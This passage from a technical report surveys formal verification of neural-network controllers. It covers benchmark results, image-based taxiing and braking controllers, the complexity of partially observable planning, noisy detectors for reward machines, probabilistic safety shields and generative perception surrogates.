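| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | CROWN-Reach found a proof in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | all four tools found a proof, in 2 to 33 s |
| Drone reaching and holding an altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | CORA found a proof in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
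| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | no tool found a proof |

The first benchmark is the most similar to this report's car example. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the car behind must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The proof takes seconds at most, but it covers only the next five seconds and only initial speeds of 30 to 30.2 m/s for the car behind.

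The difficulty of a safety proof depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA proved the 12-variable drone safe, while the four-variable docking task remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the docking task's safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's position. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states CORA computed grew too large to prove safety. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of initial velocities. Balancing a pole on a cart is also difficult. The controller acts 50 times per second for ten seconds, and CORA found a proof only for initial ranges 40% as wide as the benchmark requires.

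The way a controller is trained can make its safety much easier to prove. The two robot controllers in the table are the same size, but the robust one was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. Splitting the initial set also helped, but it added computation. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one.

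The tools also found controllers that break their rules. Three tools confirmed within seven seconds that an aircraft controller with 12 state variables could leave its safe range.

A verdict can also depend on how a tool models the timing of the controller's updates. Three tools modeled a pendulum controller as updating its action every 0.05 seconds and proved that it satisfied its rule. The fourth, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

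In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to each instruction with one of several accelerations. Some tools could not handle all the options, so Sasaki and colleagues allowed them to model only one acceleration per step. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chose the worst one.

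## Why does checking become harder when the policy sees images?

Researchers often test image-based control on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A camera on the right wing takes one picture per second, and a neural network turns each picture into a steering command. The aircraft's state is two numbers, its distance from the centreline and its heading. It must stay within 10 m of the centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) reduces the pictures to 8 × 16 grey pixels, but the network still has 128 inputs instead of two.

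An image gives the policy more inputs, so a proof takes more computation. Unlimited computing power would remove that difficulty, but three others would remain. First, nobody can write down which pixel arrays are views of a runway. Second, the rule limits distances in metres, which the network has to infer from pixels. Third, two different states can produce the same image.

### The number of cells

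A proof that divides the input space into cells has too many cells to check when the input is an image. With ten intervals per variable, the aircraft's two state variables give 100 cells, but the 128 pixels give 10^128. Even with only two intervals per pixel, dark and bright, there are 2^128 cells, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 10^22 years. The original colour picture is even larger, with 216,000 numbers.

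Checking is less difficult than these figures suggest, because a verifier can split the problem into cases by which neurons are on or off instead of by pixel values. The taxiing network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) has only 32 ReLU neurons, so there are at most 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, on-off combinations, however many pixels the image has.

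A verifier could therefore plausibly bound the steering command over all possible 8 × 16 images. But most of those images are random patterns that the camera will never produce, and some of them would probably make the network steer hard left or right wherever the aircraft is. The bound would then be correct but too wide to prove anything about taxiing.

### Which images should a proof cover?

For a car that measures its gap and speed, the verifier's input set can be all gaps of 20 to 30 m and speeds of 8 to 10 m/s. Katz and colleagues point out that the taxiing network's input set would have to be all the pixel arrays that look like a runway, and nobody has a formula for that. If the set is too small, the proof leaves out images that the camera will take, and if it is too large, the verifier may raise false alarms.

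A closed-loop proof also has to connect images to states. Let O(s) be the set of images that the camera could take in state s. The commands that a policy π can give somewhere in a cell c of the state space are then

A_c = {π(o) : o is in O(s) for some state s in c}.

Once A_c is known, the proof continues as it would for a policy that observes the state. But O(s) depends on much more than the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. The position along the runway determines whether the image shows a dash of the centreline or the gap between two dashes. Clouds, the time of day, skid marks and puddles also change the pixels. In 2024, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues wrote that there was no established method for modelling the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

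In simple cases, we can calculate O(s) from geometry. In a room with known walls, for example, an ideal distance sensor has exactly one correct reading for each position and direction. Katz and colleagues note that earlier proofs for perception-based controllers relied on such an exact mapping, which often does not exist in complex real settings. They approximate O(s) with images from a trained generative network, so their proof covers only the images that this network can produce.

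With unlimited computing power, a program could run the taxiing network on every possible image, but it could not determine which images the camera will produce, because that depends on real runways, weather and lenses.

### Metres and pixels

If a verifier had every image the camera will ever take, but not the aircraft's position when each was taken, it could compute every command the network will give but could not determine whether a sharp left turn would keep the aircraft on the runway or take it off, because that depends on where the aircraft is.

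Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this gap with a car that must not pass a stop sign. The car is at position x, the sign is at m, and the car's speed is v. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at b, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

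For a car at 10 m/s with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and ε = 1 s, the sign must therefore be at least 25.4 m away. The car could cover 11 m while accelerating to 12 m/s, and would then need 14.4 m to stop. A theorem prover can establish that a car obeying this condition never passes the sign. However, the condition uses the variable m, which a car with a camera does not receive as an input. Some other component has to find the sign in the image and work out its distance, and the proof does not cover a car that gets this wrong.

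Fulton and colleagues found a similar divide between verification tools. Those for control systems could prove rules about behaviour over time, but typically for models with 10 to 15 equations about positions and speeds. Tools for vision networks could handle large images but did not model how the images followed one another. Many requirements on a vision system concern sequences of images. For example, the system should still account for a pedestrian who disappears behind a parked van.

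Neither the rule nor the network specifies which pixels correspond to a distance of 25.4 m, and more computing power would not supply that mapping. A complete description of O(s), the image the policy sees in state s, for every state would supply the mapping and the set of possible images. But the same image could still appear in more than one state.

### States that look alike

Suppose fog makes gaps of 5 m and 15 m to the obstacle look the same to the car's camera. A railway crossing covers the stretch of road from 20 m to 10 m before the obstacle. The car must never collide, and it must never drive slower than 2 m/s on the crossing. Its speedometer shows that it is moving at 4 m/s.

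If the gap is 5 m, it will be 1 m after one second, so the car's new speed must be below 1 m/s. If the gap is 15 m, the car will still be on the crossing after one second, 11 m from the obstacle, and its new speed must be at least 2 m/s. A policy without memory receives the same input in both cases and must act the same way, so it breaks the rule in at least one case.

A policy with memory may be able to tell the two cases apart. If the car last saw the obstacle clearly five seconds ago at a gap of 25 m, and has driven at 4 m/s since then, the gap must now be 5 m. If it last saw the obstacle two seconds ago at 23 m, the gap must be 15 m. But if the car starts in the fog with no earlier image, no policy can guarantee safety in both cases, however much computing power it has, though adding a radar might help.

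Look-alike states can also mislead a designer who derives rewards from a temporal formula. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which the action the agent needs in one state leads to a trap in a look-alike state. An agent that could see the state would satisfy the formula with probability 1 from either. A reward designed for such an agent rates both opening actions equally, although only one is optimal for an agent that cannot see the state.

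### How hard is it to find a safe policy?

Even if a designer knows every state, every observation and all the probabilities, it can be very hard to find out whether a safe policy exists. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare the difficulty of such questions when the agent sees the state and when it does not:

| Question | Visible state (MDP) | Hidden state (POMDP) |
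|---|---|---|
| Can some policy stay safe forever with probability 1? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can some policy stay safe forever with probability above 0? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| What is the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Can some policy satisfy "eventually stay slow forever" with probability 1? | polynomial time | undecidable |

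"EXPTIME-complete" means that an algorithm exists, but that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Unlimited computing power would therefore be enough to answer the first two questions, but not the last two, because no algorithm answers those correctly in every case. Even approximating the highest probability of staying safe is undecidable. A time limit makes the last two questions decidable, because a run of at most 100 steps, for example, has only finitely many possible histories, and a program could in principle examine every way of responding to them.

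The safe policy may also need an enormous memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a family of small environments. We can picture one of them as a robot in a building with ten circular corridors, whose numbers of rooms are the first ten primes, from 2 to 29. All the rooms look the same. The robot enters a corridor at random and has ten numbered buttons and a reset button. Each numbered button moves it to the next room or, with probability 1/2, back to the entrance, but button i is fatal in the last room of corridor i. The reset button returns the robot to the entrance from the last room of any corridor and is fatal in every other room.

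The robot does not know which corridor it is in, so it must count its steps. In the corridor with seven rooms, for example, it is in the last room whenever the count is divisible by seven. At any other count, that corridor's button is safe to press, whichever corridor the robot is in. Every numbered button is potentially fatal only when the count is divisible by all ten primes, and the robot must then press reset. This first happens at step 6,469,693,230. The environment has only 131 states, but a policy needs at least 6,469,693,230 memory states to have any chance of staying safe forever.

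Limiting the policy's memory makes the search easier but can exclude every safe policy. Chatterjee, Chmélik and Davies showed in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) that the related problem of reaching a goal with probability 1 drops from EXPTIME-complete to NP-complete if the policy has no memory.

Sometimes a policy can make the risk arbitrarily small but never zero. Suppose a truck blocks a junction and leaves in each second with probability 1/2. A car that can see the truck waits until it has gone. In fog, a car that sets off after ten seconds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting the truck, and waiting longer reduces this chance but never eliminates it. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with the same structure. No algorithm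 can determine in every case whether a policy can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Some restricted kinds of hidden state are easier to handle. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) assume that whenever the agent enters a state, it has some chance of learning exactly which state it is in. An exponential-time algorithm can then approximate the highest probability of satisfying a rule, even for rules such as "eventually stay slow forever". *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) covers cases where the hidden fact never changes, such as whether the road is icy throughout the run. For a fixed number of possible environments, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether some policy stays safe with probability 1.

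All these results are about finding a policy, and checking a given one is much easier. If the policy has finite memory and the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state, the policy and its environment form an ordinary Markov chain. Each state of the chain pairs an environment state with a memory state, and the recursion for violation probabilities works as before. But nobody has a model that specifies these observation probabilities for camera images.

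### Robustness to pixel noise

Because no one can define the set of plausible images, many verification researchers prove that a network is robust around particular images. For an image x, local robustness means that if no pixel changes by more than δ, the network's output changes by less than ε. Proving this does not require a description of a runway, since any recorded picture can serve as x, but it also does not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

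A robust network can still be wrong. One that steers straight ahead for every image is perfectly robust, because its output never changes, but it will leave the runway unless the aircraft is already pointing in exactly the right direction. The proof also covers only images close to the chosen ones. A skid mark or a shadow may change a few pixels by far more than δ, and Katz and colleagues note that noise bounds miss such variations.

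Safety depends on a sequence of decisions, but local robustness concerns only one. Small steering errors may cancel out or add up, depending on how the aircraft moves and what the camera captures next. A large error on one image may also be harmless if the next few commands correct it. Julian and colleagues therefore point out that robustness alone cannot determine how much disturbance the system can safely tolerate.

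### Searching for a failure

Julian and colleagues tested their taxiing network with adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. In 400 ordinary simulations, the network had worked well, and the aircraft was never much more than 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. The stress test then altered the camera images in a flight simulator. For each second of the run:

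1. The search chooses whether to push the aircraft left or right, and how strongly. The strength δ is the largest permitted change to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
2. A neural-network verifier called Marabou looks for the pixel changes within this limit that shift the steering command furthest in the chosen direction.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft forward, and the camera takes the next picture.

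The verifier reduces the search from 128 pixel values per second to a single number. The search is a form of reinforcement learning, with a large penalty if the aircraft is still on the taxiway at the end of the run and smaller penalties for unlikely disturbances. Julian and colleagues assume that weak disturbances are more likely than strong ones, but did not measure how often either occurs.

In the simplest version, the search can only choose between a full-strength push to the left and one to the right:

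| Largest pixel change | Failure found? | Seconds until failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | no | – |
| 0.027 | no | – |
| 0.028 | yes | 26 |
| 0.029 | yes | 24 |
| 0.035 | yes | 21 |
| 0.040 | yes | 11 |

At 0.040, constantly pushing left was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 it was not, but the search found a sequence that did so by first turning the aircraft right and then pushing it sharply left. When the search could also use weaker disturbances, it found a sequence that swung the aircraft back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. A robustness test on single images could not find such a failure, because it depends on the order of the disturbances.

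The failures also had a cause that a designer could address. The altered images darkened the lines at the edges of the taxiway, and the aircraft crossed the centreline between two dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. When Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed between dashes.

The search found no failure at 0.027, but this does not prove that the aircraft is safe at that noise level. With two options each second, a 40-second run has about a trillion possible sequences, and the search simulated only a small fraction of them. It started from one position near the centre of the taxiway, although the position of the dashes mattered. It also used only full-strength disturbances and did not include puddles or skid marks.

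Julian and colleagues also ran a random search, which missed existing failures. Instead of using the verifier, they tried 5,000 random changes to each image and kept the one with the largest effect. At a noise level of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline, even though the verifier-guided search had found changes at that level that drove it off the taxiway.

The guided search also missed better answers. With six strengths to choose from, up to 0.035, it found a sequence that took 46 seconds to make the aircraft fail. It did not find the 21-second sequence from the simpler search, which was still available and far more likely under the study's assumptions.

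## How are a rule's propositions decided from images?

On a real road, a detector has to decide from camera images whether the car is passing a start sign. The detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, and it sometimes misses a sign or reports one that isn't there. Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) that the vast majority of work on reward machines and LTL in deep reinforcement learning assumes a labelling function that makes no such errors.

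### The cost of one missed sign

The table below repeats the two runs we used to introduce the automaton for the zone rule, G(z → (s W e)). This time the detector misses the start sign (z) in the bad run and the end sign (e) in the good run.

| Step | Bad run, start sign missed | Automaton | Good run, end sign missed | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m/s, { } | outside | 10 m/s, { } | outside |
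| 1 | 5 m/s, {s} | outside | 5 m/s, {z, s} | inside |
| 2 | 5 m/s, {s} | outside | 4 m/s, {s} | inside |
| 3 | 7 m/s, { } | outside | 5 m/s, {s} | inside |
| 4 | 5 m/s, {s} | outside | 7 m/s, { } | violated |
| 5 | 7 m/s, {e} | outside | 9 m/s, { } | violated |

In the bad run, the automaton stays in *outside*, so it misses the speeding at step 3 and any other violation in that zone. In the good run, the car obeys the rule but the automaton reports a violation at step 4, and the alarm continues until someone resets it. After a missed end sign, a shield would hold the car at 5 m/s until the next end sign.

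Suppose the detector misses 2% of start signs and a journey passes through 50 zones. If the misses are independent, the chance of reading all 50 signs is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Nearly two journeys in three then include at least one zone in which the automaton checks nothing. But misses often share a cause, which changes the result:

| Cause of the misses | Chance of reading all 50 signs | Which signs the detector misses |
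|---|---|---|
| independent errors | 36% | a different one each time, one per journey on average |
| a dirty lens on 2% of journeys | 98% | all 50 on one journey in 50 |
| a tree in front of one sign | 0% | the same one on every journey |

The miss rate is 2% in all three cases, so it alone does not determine how often the car drives through a zone unchecked.

Shared causes of error also reduce the benefit of checking several images. Suppose a sign is visible in five images and the detector has a 20% chance of missing it in each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If a tree makes the detector miss the sign in all five images together, the chance stays at 20%.

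False detections are a problem even for accurate detectors, because signs are rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is correct is

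(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 65%.

If only one image in 1,000 showed a start sign, just 9% of an equally accurate detector's detections would be correct.

### Keeping a probability for each automaton state

A program can keep a probability for each state of the automaton instead of committing to one. This set of probabilities is a belief. Let b(q) be the current probability of automaton state q, and let p(σ) be the detector's probability that σ is the set of propositions true at the next step. The simplest update is

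b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · p(σ),

where the sum runs over all pairs (q, σ) for which the automaton moves from q to q′.

Suppose a car outside any zone passes a snow-covered sign at 5 m/s, and the detector gives a 40% probability that it is a start sign. The belief becomes 40% *inside* and 60% *outside*. If the car then speeds up to 7 m/s, the 40% moves to *violated*. A policy that receives the belief as input can learn to stay slow in such cases. If the detector reported only signs with a probability above 50%, the automaton would stay in *outside* and the policy would have no indication of the risk.

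Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with a simulated vehicle in a small grid world. The vehicle has to fetch a package and bring it home, where it receives a penalty if it ran a red light on the way. Its policy receives images from a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when the vehicle reverses into the junction. With the 50% cutoff, the policy learned to reverse through the junction, even on red. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so when the vehicle reversed through, the program always concluded that it had not run a red light. With a belief, the policy learned to face the junction and wait for green.

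This result suggests that a detector's error rate measured on ordinary drives may not hold for a trained policy. Training can lead the policy into situations where the detector fails, if that earns more reward.

### When the same error repeats

The update above treats every image as independent evidence. Suppose the car is stuck in traffic beside an advertisement, and the detector gives the advertisement a 10% probability of being a start sign. After k images, the belief that the car is in a zone is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 65% after ten images and 96% after 30, although the later images add no information.

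In another of Li and colleagues' environments, a robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot can check this only from inside the kitchen. While it waits outside, the update raises the belief that a given chore is done to 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps, which is 98% after ten. The trained robot wandered outside and never did the chores. The cutoff worked better here, but only by luck, because each chore was more likely to be undone than done. The program therefore treated all three as undone, and the robot went in to do them.

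The update also cannot correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the belief is 50% *inside* after the car passes an unclear sign, and a later image shows that the sign was an advertisement. The automaton has no transition for retracting an earlier detection, so the belief stays at 50%. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, in some partially observable environments, no detector can make this update correct.

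They address this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step and predicts the automaton's state directly from everything the policy has observed and done so far. The network can therefore learn that ten images of one advertisement count as a single piece of evidence. They trained such networks for three environments, using 2,000 runs in each, with the true automaton state recorded at every step. Policies that used these networks learned about as quickly and performed about as well as policies that received the true labels. An ordinary recurrent policy, which did not use the automaton, made little progress.

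However, someone must supply correct labels for the training runs and retrain the network for each new rule. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the network to learn. For a safety rule, the transition to *violated* may well be one of them.

Using a general-purpose vision model can avoid training a detector. In the traffic-light environment, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the colour of the cell the vehicle was in. Its labels were nearly as effective as those from a detector trained on correct labels. However, the images were simple drawings of a grid, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on photographs of a road.

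### Learning the rule from noisy labels

In all these experiments, the designer supplied the automaton. Prob-IRM, which Parać, Nodari and colleagues introduced in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), learns a reward machine during training even though the labels are noisy. It works as follows:

1. Bayes' rule turns each sensor reading into a probability, as in the coffee example.
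2. For each recorded run, the program draws several possible traces. At each step, it decides at random, using those probabilities, which propositions held.
3. A logic-learning program called ILASP searches for a small reward machine that classifies these traces correctly. Each misclassified trace adds a penalty, which is larger if the program drew that trace often. The machine can therefore ignore rare traces, which are probably due to sensor errors.
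4. The policy trains with a belief over the machine's states. If the belief at the end of runs disagrees too much with their actual outcomes, the program learns a new machine.

The method assumes that the outcome of every training run is known with certainty. For the zone rule, someone would have to know whether the car had broken it, even if the detector missed the sign.

The first version stored a separate value for each situation, so it worked only in discrete environments. In the 2026 version, Parac and colleagues used a neural network as the policy and added tasks with continuous motion. They tested sensors whose detections were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events in each task were noisy.

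On five of the six tasks, Prob-IRM did about as well as a reward machine written by hand. On the sixth, which required visiting four places in order, it did worse, at 80%, because of one particularly difficult set of maps. An earlier learning method that treats every label as correct solved the three office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones.

With sensors at 80%, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three places, but its performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free traces become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If the sensors label each place correctly 80% of the time, the chance of a correct trace is 51% for three places and 33% for five, even without false detections in between.

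Prob-IRM uses the simple belief update, so it also counts the same evidence several times. In the coffee example, the belief rises from 65% to 96% if the robot stays in the same cell for two more readings. Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference in their experiments. However, in a test with noise on all the relevant sensors, small chances of false detections added up and could end runs early when the policy used the handwritten machine. The machine Prob-IRM learned accumulated these errors more slowly and did better.

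These policies all observed positions and speeds directly rather than images, and the sensor noise was mostly simulated. In one test, trained classifiers supplied the labels instead, and neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine reached the best possible performance.

### Learning the labels from the outcome

Neural reward machines address the opposite problem, in which the designer knows the automaton but has no labelled images. An image classifier outputs a probability for each proposition, and the belief update uses these to compute the probability of each automaton state through the end of the run. The program then compares the predicted reward with the actual one, so it doesn't need labels for individual images. Because the update consists only of sums and products, the program can calculate how to change the classifier's weights to reduce the error.

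DeepDFA makes the automaton's transition table trainable as well. The table's entries start as probabilities, and training pushes them towards 0 or 1, so the result can be read as an ordinary automaton. A program using both methods could in principle learn the labels and the automaton from the outcomes of runs.

An outcome provides little information about any single image. If the task is to fetch coffee and mail in either order, a classifier that confuses the two still predicts every outcome correctly. It fails only when the rule changes to "coffee first". If every start sign in the training runs stands beside a speed bump, a classifier that detects bumps fits the data as well as one that detects signs, but it will miss a sign that has no bump beside it.

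Learning the automaton can fail in a similar way. Parac and colleagues describe a building in which the office can be reached only through the room with the coffee machine. The task is to get coffee and then go to the office. Prob-IRM would learn an automaton that requires only reaching the office, because every run that gets there has already passed the coffee machine. In a different building, that automaton would accept runs that skip the coffee.

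### Safety checks on detected objects

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton et al., 2021) combines object detection with a proven safety check. The policy receives the whole image. Separately, a detector extracts the positions of safety-relevant objects, and the check uses these positions to block unsafe actions. For a car approaching a stop sign, the check could be the inequality from the previous section, which lets a car at 10 m/s accelerate only if the sign is at least 25.4 m away.

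The proof guarantees safety if the detected positions are correct, the model describes how the car moves, and the run starts in a safe state. If the sign is 24 m away but the detector reports 26 m, the check allows the car to accelerate, and the car may then stop 1.4 m past the sign. If the detector misses the sign, the check has no position to use and blocks nothing. One way to relax the assumption that detected positions are correct is to prove safety for every position within a known error bound of the detected one.

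Another is to use the detector's probabilities directly. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, describe a shield that makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. The designer writes rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9", and a neural network estimates from the image how likely an obstacle is. A probabilistic logic program combines the two to calculate P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the policy π to

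π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy's actions.

Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and braking is always safe. The network gives an 80% probability of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with 90% probability. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the policy's action is safe with probability 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 50% to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 22%, which reduces the probability of a crash from 36% to about 16%.

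Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the shield's own model. But a 16% risk of a crash is still very high. A conventional shield would round the obstacle's 80% probability up to certainty and forbid accelerating, which is safer in this case. If the probability were 40%, however, the conventional shield would treat the road as clear and leave an 18% risk of a crash, while the probabilistic shield would reduce it to 14%.

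To lower the risk further, the training method also penalises the policy for a low probability of safety. Yang, Marra and colleagues tested it on two grid games and a car-racing game, with detectors that were more than 99% accurate. The table shows how many fewer violations it had during training than two alternatives:

| Compared with | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 50.2% fewer | 51.3% fewer |
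| conventional shield with readings rounded to 0 or 1 | 25.7% fewer | 24.5% fewer |

The probabilistic shield's advantage over the conventional shield was no larger with noisy sensors than with perfect ones, so better handling of sensor noise can't explain most of it. The advantage more likely arises because the policy trains through the shield and learns about the safety of all available actions, including those it does not take.

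In the racing game, the conventional shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected where the grass was but did not measure the car's inertia. This shield follows the design of Hunt and colleagues but uses the same simple rules as the probabilistic shield, so the result does not contradict their proof. It shows that correct detections are not enough if the check ignores how the car moves.

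Looking further ahead makes the probabilistic shield safer, but the computation required grows quickly. In a version of *Pacman*, checking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30% but increased the compiled logic program from 116 elements to 8,246. With four steps, the program had 373,676 elements and took 27 seconds to evaluate. The calculation also treats the detector's readings as independent, so its probabilities would be wrong if fog hid several obstacles at once.

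### Rules about the detections themselves

Some temporal logics describe the detector's output instead of the road. In Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), a formula can refer to the objects detected in an image, their classes and the detector's confidence in each. It can also record when an object appeared and refer to that time later. For example, a formula could require that if the detector reports a stop sign with at least 80% confidence, it must report the same object as a stop sign with at least 50% confidence in each of the next three images.

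A sign with confidences of 90%, 85%, 30% and 90% in four successive images violates this rule, because a real sign does not vanish for one image and then return. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) adds operators for the regions that objects occupy in the image. A rule can then require the box around a sign to overlap its box in the previous image, or require two boxes to stay apart.

Engineers can check such rules on recorded video without knowing what was really on the road, so the rules are useful for finding faults in a detector. Checking them requires a program that tracks each object from one image to the next, and that program can also make mistakes.

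The example rule does not catch errors that the detector makes consistently. If the detector never reports a start sign behind a tree, the rule is still satisfied, because it applies only to objects that the detector has reported. The rule is also satisfied if the detector reports an advertisement as a start sign with 90% confidence in every image. Finding these errors requires comparing the detections with the actual signs.

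## Can a verifier work with a learned model of the camera?

A closed-loop proof for a camera-based policy needs the set of images the camera could take in each state, and nobody can write that set down. Katz and colleagues replaced it with the output of a neural network, a generator g that takes the state s and a few extra numbers z, called latents, and returns an image g(s, z). The latents represent whatever changes the image without changing the state. For the car, s could be the gap and z the lighting.

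Feeding the generated image into the policy π gives a single network, π(g(s, z)), that turns a state and some latents into an action. For the taxiing aircraft, this reduces the verifier's inputs from 128 pixels to four numbers, the two state variables and two latents. The image is now only an intermediate layer of the combined network. The set of actions that the policy can take in a cell c becomes

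A_c = {π(g(s, z)) : s is in c and z is in Z},

where Z is a chosen range of latents. The closed-loop methods for policies that observe a few numbers then work as before. A generator that replaces the camera in this way is a perception surrogate.

### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

Katz and colleagues took 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They shrank the pictures to the policy's input size and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator receives a picture with its state and estimates whether the picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. The two latents had to account for differences such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.

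The best generators have convolutional layers, which most verifiers could not handle at the time. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional generator, then trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to reproduce its images. They also tried training the plain network directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to generate only views between two dashes, a common GAN failure called mode collapse. A proof using that generator would not have covered any view of a dash.

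They divided the state space into 128 × 128 cells, and a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell. The resulting graph of cells gave two results:

- **The aircraft stays on the runway.** This holds from any position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft points outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.
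- **The aircraft moves towards the centre.** If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the set of reachable cells shrinks for 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline and then stops changing. The aircraft therefore never leaves that region afterwards.

Both proofs let the latents vary between −0.8 and 0.8, although training used −1 to 1. Near the ends of the full range, the generator often produced images with artefacts. Narrowing the range removes unrealistic images from the proof but can also remove realistic ones.

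### Measuring what the generator leaves out

To find out how many real images the generator can reproduce, Katz and colleagues defined a recall metric. For each training image o_i, taken in state s_i, a verifier searches the latents for the closest generated image:

d_i = min over z in Z of ‖o_i − g(s_i, z)‖.

The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall at a threshold r is the share of training images with d_i ≤ r. Because a verifier finds the minimum distance, a large d_i shows that the generator cannot produce a close match for training image i, not just that the search missed one.

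By this measure, the copied generator was clearly better than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the other generator's worst match was missing large parts of a dash.

Recall can rank generators, but it does not show whether a remaining difference affects the steering. In the stress test by Julian and colleagues, changes of at most 0.028 per pixel drove the aircraft off the taxiway. If all 128 pixels change by that much, the distance is 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. An image could therefore count as covered at r = 0.32 and still differ from its closest match by a dangerous amount. However, the stress test chose the worst pattern of changes every second, and a generator's errors are unlikely to do the same.

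The metric also used the training images, which all came from one stretch of runway in a simulator. High recall on them does not show how well the camera model represents puddles or other weather.

### A car that has to brake

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found that the cell method loses much of its precision because it treats the state and the action as independent within a step and rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. They attached the equations of motion to the combined network and joined several copies of the loop, so that rounding happens only every two or three steps. On the taxiing task, the region in which the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240. Handling two steps at once took nearly 4,000 hours of computation, compared with 51 hours for one.

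In the second benchmark, a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. It starts up to 60 m away, moving at up to 30 m/s. The two state variables are the gap and the speed, and only the gap is estimated from the camera. One network makes this estimate from a 32 × 32 image, and another turns the estimate and the true speed into a braking command, 20 times per second.

Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 100 × 100 cells. With a greyscale GAN as the surrogate, simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the others safe. Two steps at a time proved 384 safe, and three steps at a time proved 2,669 safe, leaving 3,868 cells (38.7%) unresolved.

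The one-step method failed even for a nearly stationary car 60 m from the obstacle. A cell is 0.6 m long, but a car at 0.2 m/s moves only 1 cm per step, so rounding makes the car falsely appear to creep from cell to cell, as in the earlier braking example. With 10 decisions per second instead of 20, only 7.4% of cells remained unresolved, although the controller was slightly less safe.

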